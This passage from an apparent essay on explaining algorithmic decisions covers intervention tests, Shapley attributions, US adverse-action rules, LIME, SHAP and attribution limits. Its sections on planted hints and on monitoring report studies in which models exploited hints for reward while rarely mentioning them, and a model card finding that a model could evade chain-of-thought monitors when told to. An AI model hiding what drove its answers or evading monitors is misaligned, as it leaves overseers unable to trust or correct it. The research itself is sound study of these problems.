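The second experiment used questions with two steps, like the *Lion King* riddle, in which the model must first identify Simba and then his enemy. Yavuz replaced the values of 12 neurons with their values from a question that asked only for the first step. The model then usually began its answer with the intermediate name, in 9 of 11 cases for both Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Replacing the values of random neurons never had this effect. This is better evidence that the 12 neurons were related to the question. But values from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption.

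The full set of 12 neurons was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the preferred answer in the Qwen model, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. Among the cases where the full set worked, there were two groups with no neurons in common that could each change the answer on its own in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. The problem that Méloux and colleagues found in toy networks therefore also seems to affect models trained on ordinary text, at least small ones.

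The problem may be less serious when a model strongly favors its answer. Separate groups existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model mildly favored the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it did so strongly. Yavuz chose the dividing line between mild and strong after seeing some of the results, and the questions differed in other ways, so this pattern needs testing on new questions.

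## Information use: what a decision actually drew on

Yavuz changed neurons inside a model to find out which of them an answer depended on. An investigator can test the information that goes into a system in the same way, with only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs. People who ask what a decision was based on are often told what information the system had available, which can be a much longer list than the facts that affected the result.

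### Available, supplied and used

Suppose the landlord subscribes to a database that makes every applicant's court cases, former addresses and past jobs available to the software. For Applicant A, the software looked up only eviction filings and gave the formula three numbers. Those three numbers are the information supplied for the decision. Information use is narrower still, because an output uses an item only if a different value for that item would have led to a different output.

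The landlord's contract with the database company shows what information was available, and a log of the request shows what the software supplied, but neither shows what the decision used. For example, the software might send the formula each applicant's number of pets even though training had set the weight on pets to zero. The log would then list the number of pets for every applicant, although that number never affected a decision.

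To test whether a decision used an item of information, an investigator changes the item, holds everything else fixed, runs the system again and compares the outputs. Removing A's filing turns the rejection into an acceptance, so the decision used the filing. For income, the result depends on the size of the change. Raising A's income ratio from 2.5 to 2.6 moves the probability only from 0.45 to 0.46, and the landlord still rejects the application, but at a ratio just above 4, A passes. An answer to "Did my income count?" therefore has to specify whether it is about the probability or the decision, and which other income A's is compared with.

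### When removing either item changes nothing

This test can miss information that plainly mattered. Applicant D has rented for one year, earns 1.5 times the rent and has an eviction filing.

| D's file | Score z | Probability | Decision at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | -1.1 | 0.25 | Reject |
| Without the filing | 0.1 | 0.52 | Reject |
| With an income of 4 times the rent | -0.1 | 0.48 | Reject |
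| With both changes | 1.1 | 0.75 | Accept |

The filing and the income were each enough to cause the rejection, so an investigator who tests one item at a time will wrongly conclude that neither affected the decision. The probability rises with each change, which is a clue to their influence, but some systems offer no such clue. If a rule rejects anyone flagged by either of two screening companies, and both have flagged D, removing one flag leaves the output exactly as it was.

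In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick proposed a method that handles such cases. They choose a quantity of interest, such as the chance that the software accepts D. They then replace one of D's inputs with a value drawn at random from the population of applicants, independently of D's other inputs, and measure how much the quantity changes. They can also replace several inputs at once.

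Suppose that 90 per cent of applicants have no filing, and that 40 per cent earn 4 times the rent while the rest earn 1.5 times. Replacing D's filing alone leaves the chance of acceptance at zero, and so does replacing the income alone. Replacing both raises it to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. To divide this between the two inputs, Datta and colleagues use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing out what a group achieves together:

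φᵢ = average over all orderings of [v(S ∪ {i}) - v(S)]

Here v(S) is the change from replacing the set of inputs S, and S contains the inputs that come before i in the ordering. Whichever of the filing and the income comes first adds 0, and the other then adds 0.36. The average is 0.18 for each, whereas the one-at-a-time test gave both zero.

Removing only the filing would not improve D's chances at all, so the figure of 0.18 does not mean a gain of 18 percentage points. An applicant who wants to know what to fix is better off with the table. Independent random draws can also create impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years of rental history, and a model's output for them may reveal little about how it treats real people. The number of sets also doubles with each extra input, so an analyst has to estimate the values from a sample when a model has many inputs.

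### Information that arrives through a proxy

Datta and colleagues replace inputs independently because inputs are often correlated. Their example is a removals company whose hiring software receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights. The software may favour men because it uses gender, or because it uses lifting ability. A list of who got the job cannot show which, but changing the gender on an application while keeping the lifting ability the same can show whether the software uses gender.

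Changing an attribute to test whether a decision used it works only if the attribute is an input. Suppose a lender is not allowed to consider religion and does not ask about it. Its model subtracts 0.8 from the score of anyone who lives north of the river, where 80 per cent of one religion's members live, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. The model has no religion field to change, so the test detects no use of religion. Yet members of that religion lose 0.48 points more on average than other applicants, which is 0.8 × (0.80 - 0.20).

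An investigator can detect this by changing the quantity of interest to the gap between the two groups' average scores. Replacing everyone's address at random removes the part of the gap that the address produces. But the investigator needs to know each applicant's religion, which the lender deliberately did not collect, so showing that a decision drew on excluded information can require more data than making the decision did.

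Whether such a model "uses" religion depends partly on how use is defined. In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), Datta and other colleagues count a step in a computation as proxy use if it is closely associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output. An address with a weight of zero would not count, because it has no influence on the output. Unlike current US credit rules, their definition does not require anyone to have intended the effect.

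### What US lenders must tell a rejected applicant

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles people whom a lender turns down to a statement of the principal reasons. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored", which excludes information that was merely available. If a person made the decision, the reasons must relate to what that person actually reviewed in the file. If a scoring system made it, they must relate to factors in the score, and the lender may not omit any factor that was a principal reason.

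The duty does not require a full explanation. A lender must name the age of the applicant's car if that was a principal reason, even when its link to creditworthiness is unclear. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. In the scoring system Taylor described, newcomers did better than people who had stayed three years. An applicant given only that phrase could not tell whether the stay had been too long or too short. Selbst and Barocas therefore treat these notices as a response to inscrutable models, not to nonintuitive ones.

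Lenders also have some choice about which reasons come first. The CFPB accepts two methods, and any other that gives substantially similar results. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the minimum, or with the average among all applicants. Regulation B covers credit, not tenancies, but a lender could use the landlord's formula. With invented averages, Applicant A's points compare as follows.

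| Factor | A's points | Average at or just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental history | 1.0 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Income ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Eviction filing | -1.2 | -0.12 | -0.12 |

A falls short only on the filing when compared with applicants near the pass mark. Compared with all applicants, A falls short by 2.0 on rental history and 1.08 on the filing, so rental history becomes the leading reason. Both notices would be accurate, but A is more likely to see that the filing comes from a stranger's court case if it is listed first.

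#### Complex models

In a simple formula each factor has its own points, and the comparison takes minutes. A complex model may have no such points, in which case the lender has to estimate each factor's influence with a method like the one Datta and colleagues proposed. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB barred lenders from using complex algorithms if they could not then give specific and accurate reasons, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). The agency added in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) that lenders could not rely on a standard checklist of reasons if nothing on it accurately identified the real one.

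Neither circular is in force, as the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The underlying duty remains, because the wording on factors "actually considered or scored" comes from the commentary on the regulation, which still contained it in August 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's version of Regulation B, in a copy on CustomsMobile, ticking a listed reason is likewise not enough if the lender did not use that factor. The withdrawal did remove the CFPB's statement that complexity is no excuse. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, writes that the agency restored it in a "Circular 2026-03" on 5 May 2026, but no CFPB publication appears to confirm this.

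#### Sources and proxies

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires lenders to disclose when they relied on information from an outside source. The CFPB treats this duty as separate from the duty to give reasons. Applicants who learn that the lender used a credit report still do not know what in the report counted against them. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that when a refusal involves rental history, the borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record. It also reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending decisions.

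On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that removes the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a neutral practice could count as discrimination because of its results. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* quotes the new comment, which covers neutral criteria only where they work as proxies designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people on a protected ground. For the lender with the river, the gap of 0.48 would not be enough to show discrimination. An investigator would also need evidence of why the lender chose addresses, which the model does not contain. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations are challenging the rule in court (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). The National Law Review does not list the notice duty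 among the rule's core changes.

### What a log of a language model's input proves

Suppose the landlord replaces the formula with a language model that reads each application and writes an assessment. The model also receives a system prompt with the operator's standing instructions. It may also receive documents from a search, notes stored in memory from earlier conversations, and results from tools such as a court records lookup. The software joins all of this into one long passage.

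An accurate log of that passage proves that the model received each item in it, and can prove even more about an item that is missing. If a former landlord's letter is not in the passage, it cannot have affected the assessment directly, although a summary in the model's memory or a copy in the training data might have. To support this conclusion, the log has to record the passage after the software has shortened it to fit, because the model never received any document that the search found but the software then cut. NIST's draft documentation templates cover datasets and models, so they would not require such a log. METR's false transcripts show why somebody also has to check the log's accuracy.

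The investigator cannot tell from a log whether the assessment depended on any particular item. The investigator can remove the court record and run the model again, but one rerun proves little because answers vary between runs. Suppose the model recommends rejection in 18 of 20 runs with the record and in 6 of 20 without it. The record clearly made rejection more likely, but the investigator cannot conclude that this applicant would have passed without it, since the model sometimes recommended rejection anyway.

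### Citations the model did not need

Some systems cite retrieved documents in their answers, but these citations may not show what the model used. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as correct if the document supports the statement, and as faithful if the model relied on the document to make the statement. A reader can check correctness by reading the document, but not faithfulness.

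A cited document can support an answer even if the model did not use it. This happens when a model answers from what it learned in training and then attaches a document that happens to agree, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. In their experiment, up to 57 per cent of citations were unfaithful, though that is the top of the range and not a typical rate. An unfaithful citation can still lead a reader to good evidence, but it misleads anyone who wants to know whether the answer would have changed if the document had been wrong.

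Applicant D's problem also arises when a model is given a document. If the trained weights and the document each supply the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, removing the document does not change the model's answer, whether or not the model used it. An investigator could edit the document to name Sydney and see whether the model answers "Sydney". This shows which source the model follows when the two disagree, but a model that doesn't follow a false document may still use a true one. The test works best on facts that the model could not have learned in training, such as the contents of a private letter.

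### Planted hints

The chain of thought that precedes a model's answer might reveal what information the model used. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the options, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If adding the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, the researchers counted the hint as used. They then checked whether the chain of thought disclosed that the model had relied on it.

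Claude disclosed the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left it out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In a separate experiment, models trained with reinforcement learning could earn rewards for wrong answers by exploiting hints. They learned to do this almost every time, but in most of the training environments they mentioned the hints in less than 2 per cent of cases.

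The method for detecting use is the intervention test, which has the same weaknesses here. It misses hints that confirmed an answer the model would have given anyway. It can also count a hint that had no effect, because models sometimes change their answers by chance. Chen and colleagues corrected for these chance changes by using the rate at which models switched to an option that no hint had suggested.

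#### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights. With the five kinds of hint that added text to the question, models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 runs, about a third. Young set the temperature to zero and ran each question once without a hint, so a few of these switches may be due to the small variations that Thinking Machines found rather than to the hint.

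Overall, the models disclosed the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of weights active for each token explained hardly any of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the two studies counted disclosure differently.

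Young's data show how much the method of counting matters. He measured disclosure in two ways. The first used a language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second searched for keywords, then used a panel of three models to judge only the cases where the search found nothing.

| Hint | Judge alone | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
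| An expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the expert's opinion probably arises because a chain of thought can mention the professor and then give other reasons for choosing the same option. The keyword search counts this as disclosure, although the mention shows only that the model received the hint, which the log would show anyway.

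Most users read only the answer, which is even less informative than the chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought and 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young describes this as the models suppressing their acknowledgment of the hint, though short answers also leave out most of the reasoning unrelated to the hint.

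*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which uses models with about 3 to 8 billion weights, argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any short text about a large computation leaves things out, and an incomplete account need not be false. For instance, the hint might prompt reasoning steps that really do lead the model to the hinted option. This is a fair objection to calling every omission a false explanation, but it is less help to a person who asked whether the professor's opinion affected the result, because the explanation leaves out the fact they asked about.

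### Which information a model can put into words

A model may also use information in a form that its reports do not draw on. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal representations that Claude models can put into words. For each word or fragment in a model's vocabulary, they calculated the direction of change in the model's internal state that, on average over a thousand texts, would make the model more likely to produce that word at that moment or later. They could then see which directions were active and swap one for another.

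The swaps changed the model's reasoning as well as its reports. Given a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. When the researchers replaced its internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, the model gave the answer that matched the swapped-in concept 70 per cent of the time.

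In other tasks, the model used the same information by a different route. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal state.

| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
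| Say whether a passage with an added French sentence changes language | Yes | Yes |

To continue a Spanish passage in Spanish, the model must use information about the passage's language. But this use did not depend on the representation behind its report of the language, and the results were similar across eight passages. In a related test, the model continued a text whose lines had a certain width. It broke the lines in about the right place, though no number for the width appeared among the reportable representations. When the researchers asked for the width, the number appeared among them, and the model could state it.

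An answer about what a model used may therefore come from a representation that the original task never relied on. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues consider it an approximation. Their experiments tested languages and line widths, not planted hints. The results suggest one way a report can miss information that a model used, but they do not establish that this is why the models in the hint experiments left hints out.

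### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra

Developers also monitor chains of thought for misbehaviour, often using another model to read them. A chain of thought can serve this purpose without including everything the model used. As Young notes, other researchers have argued that an unfaithful chain of thought can still be useful for monitoring if it contains signs of the relevant behaviour.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported in the model card for GPT-6 Astra, its newest model, a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can work from the model's chain of thought, compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that the evidence comes largely from tests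 in which it instructed the model to do so, and that overall Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Those tests measure what the model can leave out when told to, whereas Chen and colleagues measured the rate of disclosure when nobody had asked the model to hide anything.

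## Whether an explanation requires disclosure

The researchers who planted hints in multiple-choice questions could tell when a model's stated reasoning left a hint out, because they had written the hints and could ask each question again without one. A rejected applicant can seldom do anything like that. The landlord gives a reason, and the applicant has to decide whether to believe it. Many people conclude that nobody can explain a machine learning system unless its owner discloses the data, the algorithm and the information behind its outputs. Their argument has three premises:

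1. A correct explanation of an output cites what actually produced it.
2. What produced it lies in the training data, the computation and the information the system used.
3. Nobody can find these causes, or check a claim about them, without access to them.

Even if all three are true, it does not follow that the landlord has to disclose anything. The landlord already has access to the software and can work out why it rejected someone without telling anybody. Only outsiders need disclosure to find or check the explanation. The conclusion is also trivially true in one sense, because anyone who gives an explanation discloses something. For example, "The eviction filing counted against you" reveals one of the inputs and its effect. The claim is worth arguing about only if it means that an explanation needs more disclosure than it already contains.

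### Four meanings of "requires"

The word "requires" is also ambiguous. Applicant A had two years of rental history, an income 2.5 times the rent and an eviction filing, and got a probability of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.60. Saying that an explanation of this result requires disclosure could mean that one of four things is impossible without it.

| Disclosure is necessary for an explanation to | What this would mean for Applicant A |
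|---|---|
| Exist | Without disclosure, A's rejection has no correct explanation |
| Be found | Without disclosure, nobody can work out that the filing decided the matter |
| Be checked | Without disclosure, nobody can tell whether "because of the filing" is correct |
| Be understood | Without disclosure, A cannot grasp what "because of the filing" means |

The claim about existence, that there is no explanation without disclosure, is false. On the day of the decision, the filing lowered A's probability from 0.73 to 0.45, and that would be true even if the landlord had kept the file secret. If the landlord later destroys the file and the weights, nobody may ever find the explanation, but the rejection still had one. A person could reply that an explanation is something people give each other, so an unspoken one does not count. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter,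 2019) does use the word for ways of exchanging information about a phenomenon. But on that usage the claim about existence is trivial, because giving an explanation discloses something.

### The case for disclosure

Balkow and Eckardt (2019) call transparency a prerequisite for explainability in *Transparency and explainability of algorithmic systems*, a discussion paper from Initiative D21, a German association concerned with digital society. By transparency they mean only providing information. Information becomes explainable when a particular person understands how it came about and what its immediate effects are, which depends on that person's background and on the language of the explanation. They point out that EU data protection law requires companies to give people the data stored about them on request, but that someone who asks can expect a long list of data points with no commentary.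 Such a list provides transparency without explainability, and they add that too much information can hinder understanding.

The claim that transparency is necessary follows almost directly from these definitions. If explaining means presenting information in a form that suits the listener, the explainer must have information to present. The landlord has that information, but the argument does not establish how much of it the applicant must receive. Balkow and Eckardt allow for an intermediary, an external auditor who examines the data, models and processes over the system's whole life. Technical experts read the source code, legal experts assess the system's behaviour, and communication experts put the findings into plain language. If the auditor then publishes a report, they say, the system can be explainable without complete transparency. Their position therefore supports disclosure to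 somebody who can use the information, but leaves open whether the public or the applicant needs to see all of it.

Creel draws on some leading philosophical accounts that hold that explaining something means describing its mechanism, by identifying its parts and the causal relations among them. On those accounts, someone who sees only the inputs and outputs of a completely opaque system lacks a sufficient basis for an explanation, because they have not identified any parts. For example, the Clock and Pizza networks both get the sums right by different methods, so correct sums alone don't show which method a network uses.

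Creel's argument depends on the question being about the mechanism. If A asks why the software rejected the application when it could have accepted it, the answer "because of the filing, without which you would have passed" is correct without any reference to the software's internal parts. Her argument is strong for NIST's "how" question but much weaker for "why" questions like this one. Because she leaves concealment aside, her conclusion supports a duty of disclosure only if the people who need information about the mechanism don't already have it.

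### Explaining the world with an opaque model

Most objections to the premise about where the causes lie come from philosophers of science. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that scientists can understand a phenomenon through a model they do not understand.

One of her examples is a model of residential segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling, who first ran it with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. Each coin stands for a household, which moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind. The moves continue until every household is content, and by then the board has separated into blocks. People can learn from this how mild preferences could segregate a city, whether they use coins or a computer, and whichever programming language they choose. Similarly, a program can compute 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 by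 keeping a running product or by postponing the multiplications until it reaches 1. A climate scientist whose model includes such a product does not need to know which method the program uses.

In Sullivan's view, the limit on understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent. Schelling's board shows that preferences could produce segregation. Explaining why a real city is segregated requires evidence from outside the model about whether its residents move because of such preferences or are kept apart by, for instance, institutional racism. She applies the same reasoning to Deep Patient, a neural network that predicts conditions such as schizophrenia and severe diabetes from patients' medical records. It is more accurate than competing models, though its developers cannot say how it makes its predictions.

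Sullivan distinguishes explaining how a model works from using the model to explain something else. The argument for disclosure is about the first, which includes explaining why the software rejected A. Why tenants with eviction filings pay less reliably is a question about tenants, so better evidence about them might answer it, but the weight of -1.2 does not. Sullivan accepts that anyone who asks how a model is built needs to know how it is built, so her argument does not show that outsiders can explain A's rejection without access.

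An explanation of an output needs to include only what made a difference at the level of the question. A landlord explaining an output can leave out the details of the code, unless a coding error changed the result. A demand for all the data, code and settings is therefore usually broader than necessary, although an outsider may not know in advance which details matter.

Her argument is also more convincing for Schelling's model than for a neural network. Everyone can see the rule that drives the coins, so social scientists know which preference to look for in real cities. Nobody can name the patterns that Deep Patient responds to, which makes it hard to gather evidence that they reflect the causes of a disease. Doctors might still learn from the network that medical records contain early signs of diabetes, which gives them some understanding but doesn't explain why patients develop the disease.

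In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) describes Sullivan's view as an analogy with toy models, which offer only possible explanations until researchers have reduced the link uncertainty. Sullivan has since qualified her position, arguing in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that the need for transparency increases with inductive risk, the risk of harm if a conclusion is wrong. On this later view, a physicist sorting particle collisions might reasonably accept an opaque model that a doctor should not.

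### Trusting an output without explaining it

A second group of objections concerns why people want explanations. Those who want one to decide whether to believe an output may have another way to decide. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, defends "computational reliabilism", which he first developed for computer simulations, partly with Nico Formanek. On this view, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it was produced by a reliable system, meaning one whose outputs are correct most of the time. The evidence for reliability comes from outside the algorithm. Durán groups it into the system's technical performance, the scientific practice around it and the social processes by which a research community comes to regard it as reliable.

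He contrasts this with justification through transparency, using a 2016 study in which Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to classify people as criminals or non-criminals by their faces. It scored about 0.95 on their measure of accuracy. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as a sign that the original result was not a fluke. Durán observes that someone could trace how the network gets from the distance between a person's eyes to the label "criminal" and treat this as a reason to believe the label. A reliabilist would reject the system, because a high score on selected photographs does not establish its scientific merit, just as astronomers' good predictions with an Earth-centred model of the universe did not establish that the model was true.

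The example shows that describing a mechanism does not make its output credible. It does not show that anyone can explain an output without access, and Durán does not claim this, since he is writing about when people may believe an output. Suppose the landlord's software correctly predicts whether a tenant will pay in nine cases out of ten. A may then have some reason to take the 0.45 seriously, but still does not know that it resulted from a filing, or that the filing was a stranger's. The software could also be wrong about A, as it is in one case out of ten.

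Reliabilism also requires disclosure, because an outsider can assess a system's reliability only by seeing test results and learning how its developers specified, coded and maintained it. Kroll (2018) accepts this in *The fallacy of inscrutability*. He argues that people can always understand software through its goals and design, or through its inputs, outputs and effects, even when nobody can follow the calculation. Where a system seems inscrutable, he blames the people who chose to deploy it without establishing that it was fit for its purpose. For example, a lender's model might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay more often, but a proper review would reject the model because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. Kroll would have operators disclose their reasons for trusting a system instead of its mechanism. They would publish their assumptions and choices, and their grounds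 for considering the system adequate, but would not have to explain every output.

### Reasons that do not describe the mechanism

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, challenges the premise that looks safest of the three, that a correct explanation cites what actually produced the output. He argues that explanations meant to let people judge whether a decision was justified often need not be faithful to the computation.

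Zerilli relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of how people predict behaviour. A person could in theory predict a chess computer's next move by using physics or studying the program, but it is far easier to treat the machine as a player that wants to win and believes certain moves to be legal. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. Judges and managers explain their decisions in the same terms, as when a judge attributes a lenient sentence to the belief that the offender is sorry. Zerilli claims that an explanation of a machine's decision is often good enough for assessing that decision if it has roughly this form and tracks how the system behaves. "It treats a court case as a sign that the tenant may not pay" would qualify, even if the landlord replaced the formula with a neural network that contained no such rule.

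The second condition is the weak point, because someone has to compare the explanation with the system's behaviour in many cases to know that the two match, and A has seen only one. An explanation that tracks behaviour well can also be inadequate for some purposes. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59, which included carrying the 1, correctly predicted the answer. But the model added by a different method, so an engineer could not use the explanation to find out which sums it would get wrong. Zerilli accepts that some purposes call for deeper explanations. His argument therefore weakens the demand for faithfulness, but evidence is still needed. The argument is also more about what A can understand and evaluate than about what anyone can find out.

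The same appeal to human practice supports a more general objection. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, by Zerilli and colleagues, reviews evidence that people's decisions are often opaque. It argues that critics may be holding machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. A landlord who turns A down after an interview gives a reason, and nobody expects to examine the landlord's brain as well. According to the objection, if we accept such a reason from a person, we should accept reasons of the same quality from software.

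One reply is that people, unlike software, have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive inspection, though the software's owner may have secrets worth protecting. Another is that when a machine fails because of a technical detail, only a design-level description can explain the failure, not a statement about what the machine "believed". A third is that a single faulty model can make the same mistake about every applicant in a city, whereas a prejudiced landlord affects fewer people.

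More basically, the comparison shows only that people are used to accepting such reasons, which doesn't make the reasons correct. When much is at stake, people often don't accept them. Organisations that suspect a landlord of discrimination don't trust the reason the landlord gives, so they send pairs of similar applicants who differ in race. The comparison does count against the claim that understanding requires disclosure. Someone can understand "I turned you down because of the court case" without seeing the file, whether a person or a program made the decision.

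### What an outsider can find by asking

The premise that nobody can find the causes without access is questionable in practice, because several widely used explanation methods need only black-box access.

#### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving such statements to people affected by automated decisions, to help them understand a decision, contest it or change future ones. In the landlord's case, an analyst looks for an altered file x′ that is as close as possible to A's real file x but would pass:

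make the distance d(x, x′) as small as possible, subject to f(x′) ≥ 0.60

Here f is the model's probability. The analyst does not need to know the formula for f. To find out how much rental history would have been enough, it is sufficient to vary that one fact and watch the decision:

1. With 2 years the software rejects A, and with 4 years it accepts, so the turning point lies between them.
2. With 3 years it rejects, and with 3.5 it accepts.
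3. With 3.25 years it accepts, and with 3.125 it rejects.

After six queries, the analyst can correctly tell A that about 3.2 years would have been enough, even though nobody has disclosed a weight, a line of code or a past tenant's record. So outsiders can sometimes find a correct explanation without seeing inside a system.

The result is still of little use to A because, although true of the model, it doesn't show that the filing belongs to somebody else. An analyst who varied the filing would discover that A passes without it, but would first have to know that the software uses filings and that A's file contains one. An applicant who thinks the software considers only history and income will never try this. So even this method depends on somebody disclosing which inputs the software received. It also depends on the landlord answering six questions about made-up applicants, while most applicants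 get one answer about themselves. The answers also describe the software as it is today, not as it was when it accepted applicant C in March.

The advice also depends on how distance is measured. If adding a year of rental history counts as a small change and deleting a court record as a large one, the search will return the advice to keep renting. A landlord who chooses the measure can steer every applicant towards one kind of advice without lying.

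#### LIME and SHAP

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, explains one output by building a simple model that imitates the original in its neighbourhood. It proceeds in four steps:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the input.
2. Send them to the original model and record its outputs.
3. Fit a simple model to these results, usually a weighted sum, giving more importance to copies that are close to the original input.
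4. Report the simple model's weights as the explanation.

If a model predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and a headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. For A, it would show that each further year of rental history adds roughly 0.12 to the probability. This works well for small changes. With 1.21 more years, A would reach about 0.60, which matches the real model. With ten more years, the estimate is about 1.7, which is impossible for a probability, while the real model gives 0.99.

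Mittelstadt and colleagues warn about this. They compare such approximations to Newtonian physics, which works for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An approximation explains a model only if the person who receives it knows where it stops working. Otherwise it can be reliable locally but misleading about the model as a whole. They also show that some reasoning can't be described by giving each feature a single weight. In their example, someone has identified a creature with six legs and four wings as a bee. Learning that it has three wings would not change this person's mind, since it may have lost one, but learning that it has two might suggest a fly. To believe it was a spider, the person would need to learn both that it has eight legs and that it has no wings.

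SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses the Shapley value, the same formula Datta and colleagues used to divide a joint effect among inputs. It compares an output with the model's average output over a reference group, often the training data, and divides the difference among the inputs. For A's score, this gives the same figures as the lender's comparison with all applicants: -2.0 for rental history, -0.2 for income and -1.08 for the filing.

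These figures are correct, yet rental history again comes first, even though removing the filing alone would have got A accepted. SHAP explains why A scored lower than the average applicant, whereas A asked why the software had rejected the application. An expert could work out the answer to A's question from the figures for this simple formula, but that may be impossible for a complex model.

### When an attribution says almost nothing

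*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that figures of this kind can reveal little if the method that produces them is *complete* and *linear*, as SHAP and another popular method, Integrated Gradients, both are. A method is complete if the figures for all inputs add up to the difference between the output and the average output. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of each input, the figure for an input is the same as it would be if the model contained only that input's effect.

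For example, suppose two models use only the income ratio, and half of the reference group have a ratio of 3 while the other half have a ratio of 5.

| | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for A, at 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Probability at 3 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Probability at 5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Average over the reference group | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| SHAP value of A's income | -0.20 | -0.20 |

With one input, completeness fixes the SHAP value at 0.45 - 0.65 = -0.20 for both models. Raising A's income to 3 times the rent would improve A's chances under model M but worsen them under model N. An applicant who knows only the SHAP value cannot tell which will happen.

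Bilodeau and colleagues show that this is no rare accident. They treat the applicant's problem as a test that has to distinguish two kinds of model, say those where more income helps and those where it hurts. The test's specificity is the lowest probability of a right answer over all models of one kind, and its sensitivity is the lowest over all models of the other. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its figures,

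specificity ≤ 1 - sensitivity

Tossing a coin without looking at the model gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. The theorem holds for models flexible enough to behave differently near A than further away, such as ordinary neural networks. It does not hold for linear models, where all the common methods give the right answer.

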